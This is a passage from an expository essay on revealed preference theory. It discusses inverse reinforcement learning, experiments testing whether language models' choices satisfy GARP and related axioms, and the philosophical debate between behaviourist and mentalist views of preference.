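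An error about the environment can have the same effect. In another example adapted from Skalse and Abate, a robot on a slippery floor tries to step right, and lands directly right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right with equal probability. One reward gives it 1 for each of these moves. Another gives it −1 for landing directly right and 2 for each diagonal move. Both average 1, so an observer can't tell them apart from the robot's behaviour. On a dry floor, where the robot always lands directly right, the first reward favours stepping right and the second penalises it.

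These are worst cases. It is implausible that a commuter would lose 898 units on a riverside walk and then gain 1,005 on the way to work, and if an observer could exclude such rewards, a small error would be less of a risk. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid some of their negative results, provided the restriction doesn't exclude the true reward. They also report that in experiments by Chan and colleagues, a wrong planner could cause large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the planner became more accurate.

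Asking people to compare examples of behaviour, instead of watching them act, doesn't remove the need for such a model. Developers often train AI systems by showing people two short clips of behaviour, asking which they prefer, and using an algorithm to find a reward that explains their answers. The algorithm usually assumes that people prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, give an example where this seems wrong. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall but hasn't hit it yet. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. The second clip has the lower total because of the scrape, but most people would probably prefer it.

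Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how far the behaviour in each clip falls short of the best available. They prove that unlimited comparisons of this kind identify a reward with the right optimal policies, while comparisons based on total reward sometimes don't. In a maze where every step carries the same penalty, for example, any two clips of equal length have the same total, even if the agent heads for the exit in one and away from it in the other. In a simple driving task, their model also predicted people's answers better than the total-reward model did. Their model relies on people recognising the best behaviour when they see it, which is less likely in tasks they don't understand well.

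Some recent work allows for more than one answer. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) looks for a set of feasible rewards instead of a single one. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) examines which actions an agent might take in new conditions, given uncertainty about its whole model of the world, including its beliefs about the effects of its actions. Sometimes the observer needs only the range of possible actions. Rawat and Rust cite results showing that certain predictions about behaviour in new conditions are the same for every reward that fits the data, so an observer can make them without knowing what the agent wants.

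## Language models: choice tests on systems whose internals can be read

A person who faces the same menu twice may remember the earlier choice, get bored or try to be consistent. A language model, a system trained to continue text, can face the same menu thousands of times without these problems. If the experimenter starts a fresh session for each question, the model has no record of its earlier answers. The experimenter can also swap the options or reword the question and keep everything else the same. Anyone can run an open model, whose developer has published the numbers set by training, and record the internal scores that determine its answer.

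### Near-perfect scores on budget tests

*The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gave the standard budget test to GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. In each of 25 questions, the model divided 100 points between two goods at given exchange rates. The goods were money in two equally likely situations (risk), money now and in a month (time), money for the chooser and for a stranger (sharing), or meat and tomatoes (food). The researchers ran each of these four versions 100 times.

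Between 81 and 95 of the 100 runs in each version satisfied GARP exactly. The average CCEI was higher than that of Americans who took the same test, but it fell sharply when the researchers changed the presentation:

| Version | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, choosing from 11 listed options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Time | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
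| Sharing | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Food | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

The reworded version gave the number of points needed to buy one unit instead of the number of units one point bought. This left every budget the same, so an agent maximising a fixed utility function would have given the same answers. People's scores also fell under these changes, but less than the model's.

The test was hard to pass by choosing at random, since 99.9 percent of simulated random shoppers violated GARP. But the model may have passed by following a very simple rule, which is to divide the points in proportion to the exchange rates. Chen and colleagues fitted a utility function to its choices in each version, and the four functions were almost identical. Each put nearly equal weight on the two goods and had a curvature parameter between 0.47 and 0.52. With exactly equal weights and a parameter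 of 0.5, an agent maximises √x₁ + √x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of the two goods, and it does this by following the proportional rule. If a point buys 0.8 units of one good and 0.2 units of the other, the agent puts 80 points on the first and 20 on the second. The model proposed the same split when the researchers asked it about sharing money at these rates.

A system that copies the ratio of two numbers into its answer will satisfy GARP every time, even if it has no preference about tomatoes or fairness. It would be a strange coincidence if GPT-3.5 had the same preferences about risk, delay, strangers and food, so it seems more likely to be applying a general rule for dividing points.

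The experiment also didn't use separate sessions. Chen and colleagues sent the 25 questions without interruption, so earlier answers may have influenced later ones.

Later models have also scored well. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models from four families had average scores from 0.953 to 1.000 on questions about risk and sharing. Results for assigned roles are mixed. GPT-3.5 scored about the same whether Chen and colleagues told it to act as a young child or an elderly person. But Andrews (2026) reports in *Revealed Rationality* that Wen found in 2025 that roles such as "economist" and "biotechnology expert" substantially reduced compliance with GARP.

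*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) extends the method to moral survey questions, which don't come with prices, by varying which answers are available. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out that treating a prompt as a budget is an assumption, and that the results are sensitive to the prompt, the model, its version and the subject matter.

### The scores behind a choice

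A language model writes text in small units called tokens. At each step, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, then draws the next token at random with probabilities given by the logit formula. The scores take the place of utilities, and a setting called the temperature is the noise scale. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used this equivalence to test twelve models without asking them to reason first. Each model read the expected returns and standard deviations of two investment portfolios, labelled A and B, and answered with one letter. For the seven open models, Buchanan and Foster read the scores of the two letters directly. For the five proprietary models, they mostly estimated the probabilities by asking each question 20 to 50 times.

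They ran six tests, each with a top score of 1:

| Test | What a perfect score requires | Lowest and highest model averages |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always answers with one of the labels on offer | 0.758 and 1.000 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1.000 for all |
| Continuity | If a portfolio changes gradually from worse than another to better, the model is indifferent at some point on the way | 1.000 for all |
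| Transitivity | Its favoured options in separate pairs don't form a cycle | 0.857 and 1.000 |
| Reflexivity | It picks A and B equally often when they are the same portfolio | 0.000 and 0.836 |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio that is worse than both others doesn't change the odds between them | 0.122 and 0.920 |

The tests' names can mislead. "Completeness" here measures whether the model follows the answer format, not whether it can compare the options. The last test checks Luce's axiom, so a model can fail it and still favour the same portfolio as before.

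Some of the failures are large. Nine of the twelve models scored below 0.1 on reflexivity, meaning that one label got more than 95 percent of the choices between identical portfolios. Google's Gemma 4 had the lowest score on the last test, equivalent to the extra portfolio changing the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15.

Buchanan and Foster suggest that the same sensitivity to position explains both failures, but the correlation between the two scores across the twelve models is only about 0.24. They also write that position matters only when the portfolios are identical, and therefore causes no economic harm, but the results in their appendix contradict this. Among the open models, position decided 14 percent of choices that traded return against risk and 42 percent of choices between portfolios of about equal value, though it never overrode a clear advantage in 1,260 comparisons.

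The order in which options are shown also affects how we should read the high transitivity scores. Buchanan and Foster showed each pair in both orders and averaged out the effect of position before testing for cycles. An experimenter who shows each pair only once can find a cycle that comes from position alone. If a model picks whichever of two similar portfolios comes first, it will choose a over b, b over c, and c over a when the pairs are shown in those orders.

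### Is the score a utility?

Buchanan and Foster argue that the score is the utility that economists normally have to estimate, and that here it can be observed directly. The equivalence with logit choice doesn't establish this, because it holds for every token a model might write. After "The capital of France is", the token "Paris" has a high score, but that doesn't mean the model prefers Paris to other cities.

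To connect scores with values, Buchanan and Foster assume that

score = κ × value + a constant shared by all the options in the prompt,

where κ is positive and the same for every prompt. Their own tests count against this. Identical portfolios have the same value, so they should get the same score, but usually they don't. Adding a worse portfolio shouldn't change the gap between the other two scores, but it does.

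Still, the scores track the portfolios' contents. Buchanan and Foster assume that a portfolio's value is μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β measures aversion to risk. After they averaged out the effect of position, this formula explained 89 to 98 percent of the variation in the open models' score gaps on menus selected to make the estimates precise, and 48 to 71 percent on randomly drawn menus.

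All twelve models were averse to risk, and the highest β was nearly four times the lowest. For the smaller of two Llama models from Meta, rewording the question reduced β from 0.0091 to 0.00015, a sixtyfold change. Gemma 4's estimate stayed between 0.0044 and 0.0050 under the same rewordings. It therefore makes much more sense to talk about Gemma 4's attitude to risk in this task than about the smaller Llama model's.

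Even where the assumption works well, the scores measure a behavioural preference exactly but don't show what process produced it. By the logit formula, the gap between two scores equals the temperature times the logarithm of the odds, so anyone who asked the same question often enough could work out the gap from the answers. Reading the scores saves time and removes sampling error, but it gives the same information as an unlimited number of choices. If a model worked like the minimiser, the option it preferred least would get the highest score.

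The measurement also applies only to immediate answers. When Buchanan and Foster had four small models write out their reasoning first, the estimated position effect grew in all four. The small Llama model's β fell from 0.0091 to 0.0050. Once a model has reasoned, the scores for A and B depend on what it has just written, which may differ between attempts, so an option no longer has a single score that could serve as its utility.

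### Training a model to satisfy an axiom

Researchers can also use the axioms to change a model. Andrews proposes penalizing violations during training, which requires no human judgments about which answers are right. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60 percent to rain tomorrow and 60 percent to no rain. If it bet according to those probabilities, it would pay 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it rains and another 60 cents for a bet that returns $1 if it doesn't, losing 20 cents whatever happens. This guaranteed loss can serve as the penalty. For budget choices, Andrews suggests a penalty of 1 minus the CCEI. Another penalty is based on a test of whether a single set of beliefs and a single utility function fit a model's choices of investments.

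Representation theorems make this kind of training attractive, because a model that satisfies all the relevant axioms on a set of questions must fit some utility function on those questions. Andrews doesn't train a model this way, and warns that such a model could still have terrible beliefs and goals.

Buchanan and Foster trained the small Llama model towards two alternative targets for β, with penalties for violating axioms, including one for scoring identical portfolios differently. On new menus, the estimates of β were close to the targets, at 0.000087 for a target of 0.0001 and 0.00456 for a target of 0.0045. The reflexivity score rose from 0.836 to about 0.99 in both cases. The score for Luce's axiom rose from 0.920 to 0.948 for the lower target but fell to 0.800 for the higher one.

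A model trained to conform to an axiom doesn't necessarily use that axiom to choose. The penalty applies the axiom during training, but the trained network only has to produce answers that satisfy it. Like the maximiser, it might pick the option with the highest value without representing any axiom. It answers each question in a separate session, so it can't check its choices against each other for cycles.

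A model that reasons within one session could apply transitivity as the flat-hunter did, inferring one comparison from two others. An experimenter could test this by changing the earlier comparisons in the text and checking whether the conclusion changes.

*GARP-EFM* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2026) also shows how much conforming to an axiom can differ from operating by it. Aguiar and Kashaev trained a forecasting model to predict what people buy, using 50,000 simulated shoppers who all satisfied GARP. A program created each shopper by drawing random bundles and keeping a bundle only if it and the ones already kept satisfied GARP together. The program operates by GARP because it checks the axiom at every step, while the simulated shoppers only conform to it. The forecasting model is never given the axiom.

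The training reduced errors in predicting real people's choices by 31 percent one step ahead and by 17 to 18 percent over longer periods, even though only 20 of the 154 people satisfied GARP. The forecasting model must have learned something useful about how people respond to prices, but accurate forecasts don't show that it represents GARP.

### Do more capable models have more coherent preferences?

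In 2025, Mazeika and colleagues asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They fitted a utility function with random noise to the choices. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) recounts, the function fitted larger models' choices better, and Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop more coherent values as they become more capable.

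A utility function can fit most of a model's choices and still miss contradictions between similar options. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, looked for these contradictions by writing seven versions of each of 100 outcomes, from worst to best, and comparing every version with 30 other outcomes. If a model prefers A to B and prefers an improved version, A+, to A, it shouldn't pick B over A+. As the versions improve, the model should never become less likely to pick them.

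When the models compared two versions of the same outcome directly, they picked the better one 97.3 percent of the time. But when they compared the versions with the other outcomes, an average of only 59.5 percent of the seven-step sequences had no reversal. The averages for the 16 model set-ups ranged from 10.1 to 80.1 percent.

The test is strict because one small dip makes the whole sequence fail. The model with the lowest score, a version of GLM-4.5 without the usual training to follow instructions, still showed one of the clearest upward trends. For this model, the researchers read the probabilities directly, which reveals dips too small to show up in a count of 20 answers. The low percentages therefore partly reflect the finer measurement.

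Ajayi and colleagues also found that larger models weren't reliably more coherent. With reasoning turned on, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 58.6 percent, while the smaller GPT-5.4 Mini scored 74.3 percent. Reasoning raised the scores of all three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered the score of the standard GLM-4.5 from 79.5 to 70.7 percent.

Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, tested 20 models and reached a more favourable conclusion. They let models choose between tasks, such as which of two questions to answer, and then made them start the one they chose. More capable models had fewer cycles in their preferences.

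The two results can both be right, because three unrelated tasks often differ a lot in how much a model favours them, whereas neighbouring versions of an outcome differ only slightly. Fewer cycles may also just mean less noise. A model that picks at random from each pair produces a cycle among three options a quarter of the time, so cycles should become rarer as preferences become stronger. Wang and colleagues found that more capable models did have stronger preferences. The most capable models in these studies included GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, which may score differently.

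Wang and colleagues argue that having to do the chosen task gives the model a reason to choose what it really prefers. That works only if the model cares which task it does, which the experiment is partly meant to find out. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether fitted utilities affect anything besides choices. The researchers told seven models that their work would lead to an outcome they had ranked either high or low. The utilities predicted the models' choices, but the prospect of a higher-ranked outcome didn't reliably improve their essays, grant proposals, incident reports or translations. Other cues in the prompt did change the quality.

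*LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) found that a model's ranking of countries changes with its deployment context. One could treat the model in each context as a separate agent. That removes the inconsistency, but then a utility function measured in one context no longer predicts choices in another.

Looking further inside the model may help. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted utilities to the task choices of two open models, then looked for a pattern of internal activity that predicts a task's utility when the model reads only that task. Such a prediction might only reflect the task's topic, so the researchers compared it with predictions from a separate system that processes only the text. They also checked whether the pattern changed when the model valued the same task differently, and whether strengthening or weakening the pattern changed the model's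 choices.

The researchers describe the pattern as an evaluative representation. It is better evidence about how the model chooses than the scores for A and B, because it appears before the model has any options to choose from, and changing it tests whether it influences the choice. But the researchers found the pattern by matching it to utilities fitted to choices. With a minimiser, which chooses the tasks it likes least, they would be looking for a signal that is strongest for those tasks.

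## Do preferences exist apart from choices?

The idea of a minimiser makes sense only if an agent can like one thing more and still choose the other. Many economists deny that this is possible, at least in their professional work. These *behaviourists* about preference take "the agent prefers a to b" as shorthand for "the agent does or would choose a over b". *Mentalists* hold that a preference is a real state of the agent that helps to cause its choices. If behaviourists are right, the maximiser, the minimiser and the satisficer have the same preferences, and an observer who knows all their choices already knows what they prefer.

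### The case for behaviourism

Gul and Pesendorfer, who deny that brain measurements bear on economic models, are prominent recent defenders of behaviourism. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, find three claims in their work:

- only choices are evidence for or against an economic theory;
- the content of a theory is what it implies about choices, so two theories with the same implications are the same theory;
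- economists should describe choices, ideally, as maximising some function.

If a theory's content is only what it implies about choices, then "the agent maximises what it likes" and "the agent minimises what it likes" are the same theory in different words whenever they fit the same choices.

The behaviourist view that preferences are patterns of choice has some advantages. An economist who wants to know how a fuel tax will affect driving has to predict purchases, and can do so without knowing what drivers feel. Since most of the data are choices, the view also avoids a risky inference from choices to mental states. The same model covers drivers who deliberate, follow habits or copy their neighbours. Behaviourists can still accept that people have feelings. Beck (2024) points out in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that a behaviourist can tell a waiter she prefers red wine and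 mean it in the ordinary sense, as long as she uses the word differently at work.

Beck replies that mentalists can have most of these advantages too. Many mentalists are *functionalists*, who hold that a state is a preference or a belief because of its causes and effects, whatever it is made of. A functionalist can attribute preferences to drivers without knowing much about their psychology, and the same preference to people who reach it in different ways.

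### Choices depend on beliefs

Hausman's best-known argument against behaviourism uses *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo prefers life with Juliet to death, but he chooses to die because he believes she is dead. She has only taken a sleeping potion, so life with her is still possible. An observer who lists the options that are really available will wrongly infer that he prefers death to life with her.

In *Preferences*, Guala gives an example in which Tony and Vincent both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it better than Pizza Vesuvio, while Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed. We need to know what each man believes to infer what he prefers. But as the problem with bets showed, we also need to know something about preferences to infer beliefs from choices. Guala concludes that behaviourists reason in a circle unless they take either beliefs or preferences as given, and both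 are the kind of psychological concept they wanted to eliminate.

Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) accepts that economists need to consider an agent's beliefs, but only to describe the options. Romeo believes that he can either die or live without Juliet, so we should model him as choosing between these options. His choice then correctly reveals that he prefers death to life without Juliet. This is a limited form of mentalism, because beliefs are mental states, but preferences are still patterns of choice.

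According to Beck, Thoma has two rules for describing options. The description must fit what the agent believes about the options, and it must include any perceived feature that would change the agent's choice. Beck objects to the second rule. He argues that a feature changes someone's choice because their preferences respond to it, so an observer who looks for such features is in effect looking for the agent's motives.

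This objection seems too quick. An observer can find out whether a feature changes a choice by adding or removing the feature and watching what the agent does. Beck may be right that motives explain the result, but the observer can record it without mentioning them.

However, if we apply the rule to everything that affects choice, no agent can ever violate IIA, as with the dishes labelled by their menus. In the attraction effect, for example, we would treat "this camera when the decoy is on sale" and "this camera when it isn't" as different options. A behaviourist who wants to test the axiom needs some way to tell which features should count, and the agent's choices don't provide one.

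### Declining the last apple

In 1993 the economist Amartya Sen argued that we can't judge whether choices are consistent without knowing what the chooser is trying to do. Suppose a dinner guest would like an apple, but only one is left in the basket. She takes nothing because she doesn't want to take the last one. If there had been two, she would have taken one.

| Available | Choice |
|---|---|
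| nothing, this apple | nothing |
| nothing, this apple, another apple | this apple |

Removing the unchosen apple changes her choice, so she violates IIA and WARP, but nobody who knows her aim would call her confused. Sen's more general point is that choices can't contradict each other the way statements can. "This is the best option" and "this isn't the best option" are inconsistent whoever asserts them, but taking the apple on one occasion and leaving it on another is inconsistent only if we assume she is trying to get the same thing both times.

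A behaviourist can say that taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different options, which removes the violation. Dietrich and List discuss another version of Sen's case, in which a guest takes the medium apple when there are three sizes but the small one when the large apple is gone. They point out that this guest may have complicated preferences about apples in particular contexts, or may simply prefer bigger apples and follow a rule of politeness. The observed choices fit both accounts. In their view, one account can still be correct, because the two describe different thoughts in the guest's mind and may predict different behaviour elsewhere, for instance when the guest eats alone.

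Behaviourists can accept the example of the guest who eats alone, since what someone would choose when alone is also a fact about choice. The dispute is over accounts of an agent's preferences that agree on every choice the agent would make in any situation. Gul and Pesendorfer's position implies that no further fact makes one of these accounts right and another wrong.

### Preferences as unobservable causes

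Dietrich and List reply that scientists routinely draw conclusions about things they can't observe directly. Archaeologists dig up pots, but their theories are about the people who used them. Physicists believed in electrons when they could see only the tracks that electrons left in a cloud chamber. An economist could even accept that choices are the only admissible evidence and still be a mentalist, because the word "revealed" in "revealed preference" suggests that choices are evidence of something else.

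Their positive argument has three premises:

1. The best economic theories of decision-making contain functions that play the role of preferences and beliefs.
2. In a normal science, we should provisionally treat whatever our best theories require as real, unless we have independent reasons to doubt those theories.
3. Economics is a normal science.

Dietrich and List conclude that we should provisionally treat preferences and beliefs as real, though the functions that describe them may simplify them, as a physical model simplifies a planet. Hausman reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. He thinks preferences are more like tables and chairs than like electrons, because everyone already believes in desires before doing any economics.

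The argument is only as strong as the theories it starts from. Expected utility theory fails to predict many people's choices in Allais's problem, and its rivals differ from one another. The premises may give us reason to think that something inside people plays the role of a preference, but they don't establish which of the competing functions describes it. There is also more independent evidence for electrons than for most utility functions. If the only evidence for a preference is the choices it was introduced to explain, treating it as real adds little. To address this, Dietrich and List suggest collecting other evidence, including what people say and how their brains respond.

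An example that Beck takes from Guala shows how such evidence can help. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money to the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony would contribute if he thought others would, and regrets that the fair won't happen. Vince hates Christmas fairs. Their behaviour is the same, but Tony's regret gives us reason to expect him to contribute once his neighbours do. A behaviourist could discover the difference by waiting until the neighbours contribute, but has no obvious way to explain why Tony's regret helped predict it.

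Beck also argues that behaviourists can't use preferences to explain choices, and illustrates this with the independence axiom. Suppose someone prefers coffee to tea, and prefers a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea. The axiom requires anyone who has one of these preferences to have the other. If preferences are just choices, explaining the second preference by the first means that choosing coffee causes the person to choose the coin toss for coffee.

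Beck tests this with an account of causation on which X causes Y if changing X alone would change Y. We could change only the choice between the drinks, say by knocking the person's hand so that it lands on the tea. Whatever made them reach for the coffee would still be there, so they would still pick the coffee lottery. To change both choices, we would have to change something that causes both.

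This is a good argument that the two choices have a common cause, but that cause need not be an evaluation of coffee and tea. It could be a habit of taking whichever option mentions coffee. The person would then conform to the axiom in this case without applying it or comparing the drinks.

A behaviourist can also explain choices by their circumstances instead of by other choices. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* argues that behavioural preferences can explain well under some conditions, such as when many different inner processes would lead to the same behaviour or the environment is a significant cause. Beck accepts that circumstances cause choices, but notes that in cases like Tony's, the circumstances include the person's expectations about other people. A behaviourist who counts expectations as circumstances is relying on psychology again.

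### Does functionalism add anything?

Beck also reports an argument by Thoma against mentalism. In the example, a woman drinks coffee on most days because she likes the taste, but drinks tea before important meetings to stay calm. To fit a consistent ranking to these choices, an economist has to distinguish coffee on a quiet day from coffee before a meeting. Thoma doubts that people form preferences this detailed. On a quiet day, the woman just thinks that she likes coffee, without considering meetings.

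Beck answers that a preference needn't be a conscious thought. It can be the whole mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on one day and tea on the other, even if parts of it do nothing on most days. He adds that attributing a preference to her is informative because it rules out some mechanisms. If we observe her only on quiet days, a utility function that always puts coffee above tea fits her choices perfectly, but it describes her mechanism wrongly because the mechanism also responds to meetings.

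But a behaviourist who includes hypothetical choices would reject that utility function too, because the agent would choose tea before a meeting. So the example counts only against someone who identifies preferences with the agent's actual choices, whereas Beck's own definition of behaviourism also includes choices the agent *would* make.

Christopher Clarke has turned this kind of worry into a general argument against functionalism. He argues that functionalist claims reduce to claims about which inputs lead to which choices, unless the functionalist places unwelcome restrictions on what counts as a mental variable.

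On an undemanding version of functionalism, a preference for a over b is whatever state makes an agent choose a when both are available. The satisficer has such a state, namely its habit of looking at a before b and its judgement that a is good enough. So it prefers a to b, and so does the minimiser. All three agents with the same choice function therefore have the same preferences, and the functionalist agrees with the behaviourist about every case.

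To avoid this, a functionalist has to require more of a preference. Hausman does so by defining it as a *total subjective comparative evaluation*, the agent's own ranking of two options in light of everything it considers relevant. The satisficer never compares a with b, so it has no such ranking of them. This definition restores the difference between the agents, but we again have the problem of finding out which kind we are observing. Beck lets economic theory settle what role a preference plays, and suggests that it could be the role of such an evaluation. He doesn't say how we could tell from choices whether anything plays that role.

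### One disposition, different causes

Guala thinks both sides are wrong. On his view, a preference is a *disposition* to choose in a certain way given certain beliefs, much as solubility is salt's disposition to dissolve in water. We can know that salt is soluble without knowing any chemistry, but something about salt, the *causal basis* of its solubility, still makes it dissolve. The causal basis of a preference may differ from case to case. For example, Tony once became ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The first time he refuses it afterwards, he has a gut feeling; the second time, he remembers the illness and decides against it; by the third, avoiding it has become a habit. Guala would say he has the same preference each time.

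On this view, behaviourism fails because the disposition depends on beliefs, and mentalism fails as a general account because some agents with preferences have no psychology in the usual sense. In Guala's main example, two agents make choices that form the same cycle. One is a person buying a car, who compares two models at a time and takes the one that wins on more criteria. The other is a university committee that compares two job candidates at a time and decides by majority vote.

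| Ranking | For the car buyer | For the committee |
|---|---|---|
| x over y over z | comfort | first member |
| z over x over y | speed | second member |
| y over z over x | price | third member |

In each case, x beats y, y beats z and z beats x, by two to one. The buyer violates transitivity to save mental effort, so presenting the cars more clearly might help. The committee violates it because of the voting rule, so presenting the candidates more clearly won't help if the members still rank them as before. Because the choices are the same in both cases, someone who wants to remove the cycle also has to know which kind of agent made them.

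A functionalist could reply that the committee has mental states too, because something in it plays the right role. Guala answers that this stretches the word "mental" without giving a science that explains both agents. This part of the dispute seems largely about words. Whatever we call these states, an observer may be able to identify a disposition long before finding its cause.

Dennett's *intentional stance* offers another middle position. Someone who takes this stance towards a system predicts its behaviour by assuming that it has the beliefs and desires it ought to have in its situation, and that it acts rationally on them. For example, we can predict a chess computer's moves much more easily by assuming that it wants to win than by tracing its circuits. For Dennett, if this strategy works reliably and for a wide range of behaviour, the system really has those beliefs and desires, even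 if no separate part inside it corresponds to each one.

Ross (2025), in *The intentional stance and revealed preference*, argues that the intentional stance is the best defence of the core methods of mainstream microeconomics. On this view, an economist who fits a utility function describes a real pattern in behaviour, without needing to find the function in anyone's head first. Unlike a simple behaviourist, the economist can also allow that some choices depart from the pattern. Harrison and Ross (2023), in *Behavioral Welfare Economics and the Quantitative Intentional Stance*, propose a quantitative version for judging people's welfare and reject "naive" notions of revealed preference.

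A drawback of the intentional stance is that, like Lewis's principle of charity, it assumes considerable rationality from the start, and so favours the maximiser over the minimiser by default. That default is sensible when we interpret strangers, but it isn't evidence that no minimisers exist. Dennett also accepts that if two interpretations predict equally well, there may be no deeper fact about which is right. The forum post *Grokking the Intentional Stance* extends this to agency itself, claiming that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent.

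### The inner rational agent

Economists take mentalism furthest when they attribute consistent preferences to people whose choices are inconsistent. If someone's choices depend on how a problem is presented, many behavioural economists treat some of those choices as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without error. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (2016) that this assumes a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell.

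In an experiment by Kahneman and colleagues, students valued a coffee mug. The median valuation was $7.12 among students who had been given the mug and could sell it back, and $3.12 among students who chose between a mug and money. The difference looks irrational, since in both cases the student went home with either a mug or money. But we can't tell from the answers whether $7.12 is too high, $3.12 is too low, or neither figure is the student's real valuation.

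Infante and colleagues imagine Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. To find his true preference, we are supposed to ask what he would choose with unlimited attention, information, intelligence and self-control. They call this improved version of Joe SuperReasoner. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but this may not settle how to weigh health against enjoyment. If it doesn't, he makes no error of reasoning by following his inclination to take whatever is at the front, and his choices will depend on the display just as Joe's do.

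If we insisted that a rational person must have a complete ranking, SuperReasoner would have to fill the gap, perhaps arbitrarily. We would have no reason to think that Joe already had the ranking SuperReasoner invented.

Defenders of the inner agent might identify it with the slow, reflective part of the mind, which psychologists often contrast with fast, automatic processes. Infante and colleagues answer that the reflective part probably evolved later, to support the automatic processes, so we can't assume that it could produce a full set of consistent preferences by itself.

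Another possible reply is that people recognise their own mistakes, as Savage did with Allais's problem. The version he considered had prizes of $500,000 and $2.5 million. To decide which of his two choices was wrong, he imagined a third, between $500,000 for sure and a 10 in 11 chance of $2.5 million. He preferred the sure amount, and revised his choice in the second Allais pair to match. Infante and colleagues point out that this only added another preference to an already inconsistent set. Savage trusted the new preference, which was reasonable, but another person could have trusted the choice he gave up.

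The Cornell students' choices support them on this point, since reconsidering made those choices more consistent but not much more similar from one session to the next.

The objection applies to some mistakes more than others. Infante and colleagues accept that someone who picks the more expensive of two tariffs for identical electricity has probably made an error, because we can rank the tariffs by price without consulting the person's judgement. Similarly, if the hotel guest who never saw the second page of results would have preferred a hotel on that page, missing it was a mistake by the guest's own standards. We can't explain Joe's reversal in the same way, because he sees both the cake and the fruit.

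Some economists who correct inconsistent choices make a more modest claim. Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker consider a doctor who must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's inconsistent answers to an old survey. They propose fitting prospect theory to the answers, removing the probability weighting and the extra weight on losses, and using the remaining utilities to guide the decision. They admit that the existence of true preferences is controversial, but say their assumptions are the best they can think of when someone has to decide. Infante and colleagues don't object to this as a way of tidying data, only to the claim that the tidied preferences were the patient's own. The patient had been told the probabilities, and so may have weighted them unevenly without being mistaken about what they were.

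Fumagalli (2025) counts the inner rational agent objection among the most influential objections to theories that measure welfare by informed preferences, but argues in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* that those theories can survive it.

The objection is narrower than a general argument for behaviourism. Joe may really want to be healthy and really enjoy cake, and both states may help to cause what he does. But he may lack a complete ranking that doesn't depend on the display. If so, an observer who assumes he has one and fits it to his choices would be estimating something that doesn't exist.

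### What remains to be identified

These writers don't distinguish between conforming to an axiom, operating by it and endorsing it, but their views have different consequences for each:

| View | Conforming to an axiom | Operating by it | Endorsing it | What an observer still has to identify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviourism | A fact about choices, and therefore about preferences | Not a question for economics | A fact about what the agent says or how it revises choices, separate from its preferences | Choices from menus not yet seen and, in the moderate version, the agent's beliefs |
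| Mentalism | Evidence about preferences, given assumptions about beliefs | A real question about how the agent decides | A judgement that the agent's choices may contradict | Preferences, beliefs and the decision process, if the agent has settled preferences at all |
| Dispositions | A property of the disposition | A question about its causal basis, with different answers for people and committees | Possible only for agents that can judge rules | The disposition first, then what produces it |
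| Intentional stance | A measure of how well a rational pattern fits | A question about mechanism, which the pattern may leave open | Part of the behaviour that an interpretation must fit | The pattern that predicts best, with no hidden answer if two are equally good |

A behaviourist is still uncertain when there are few observations, as with the shopper whose two purchases fitted several utility functions. The behaviourist avoids only the ambiguities that would remain after observing every possible choice, such as the one between the maximiser and the minimiser.

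For a mentalist, those ambiguities are real gaps in our knowledge that other evidence may close. In Hausman's version of mentalism, a preference is a judgement that one option is better than another, all things considered, so someone who judges x better than y and y better than z is committed to judging x better than z. The flat-hunter who skips the final comparison infers its result from that commitment. The car buyer who counts criteria may accept the same commitment without having applied it to the cars.
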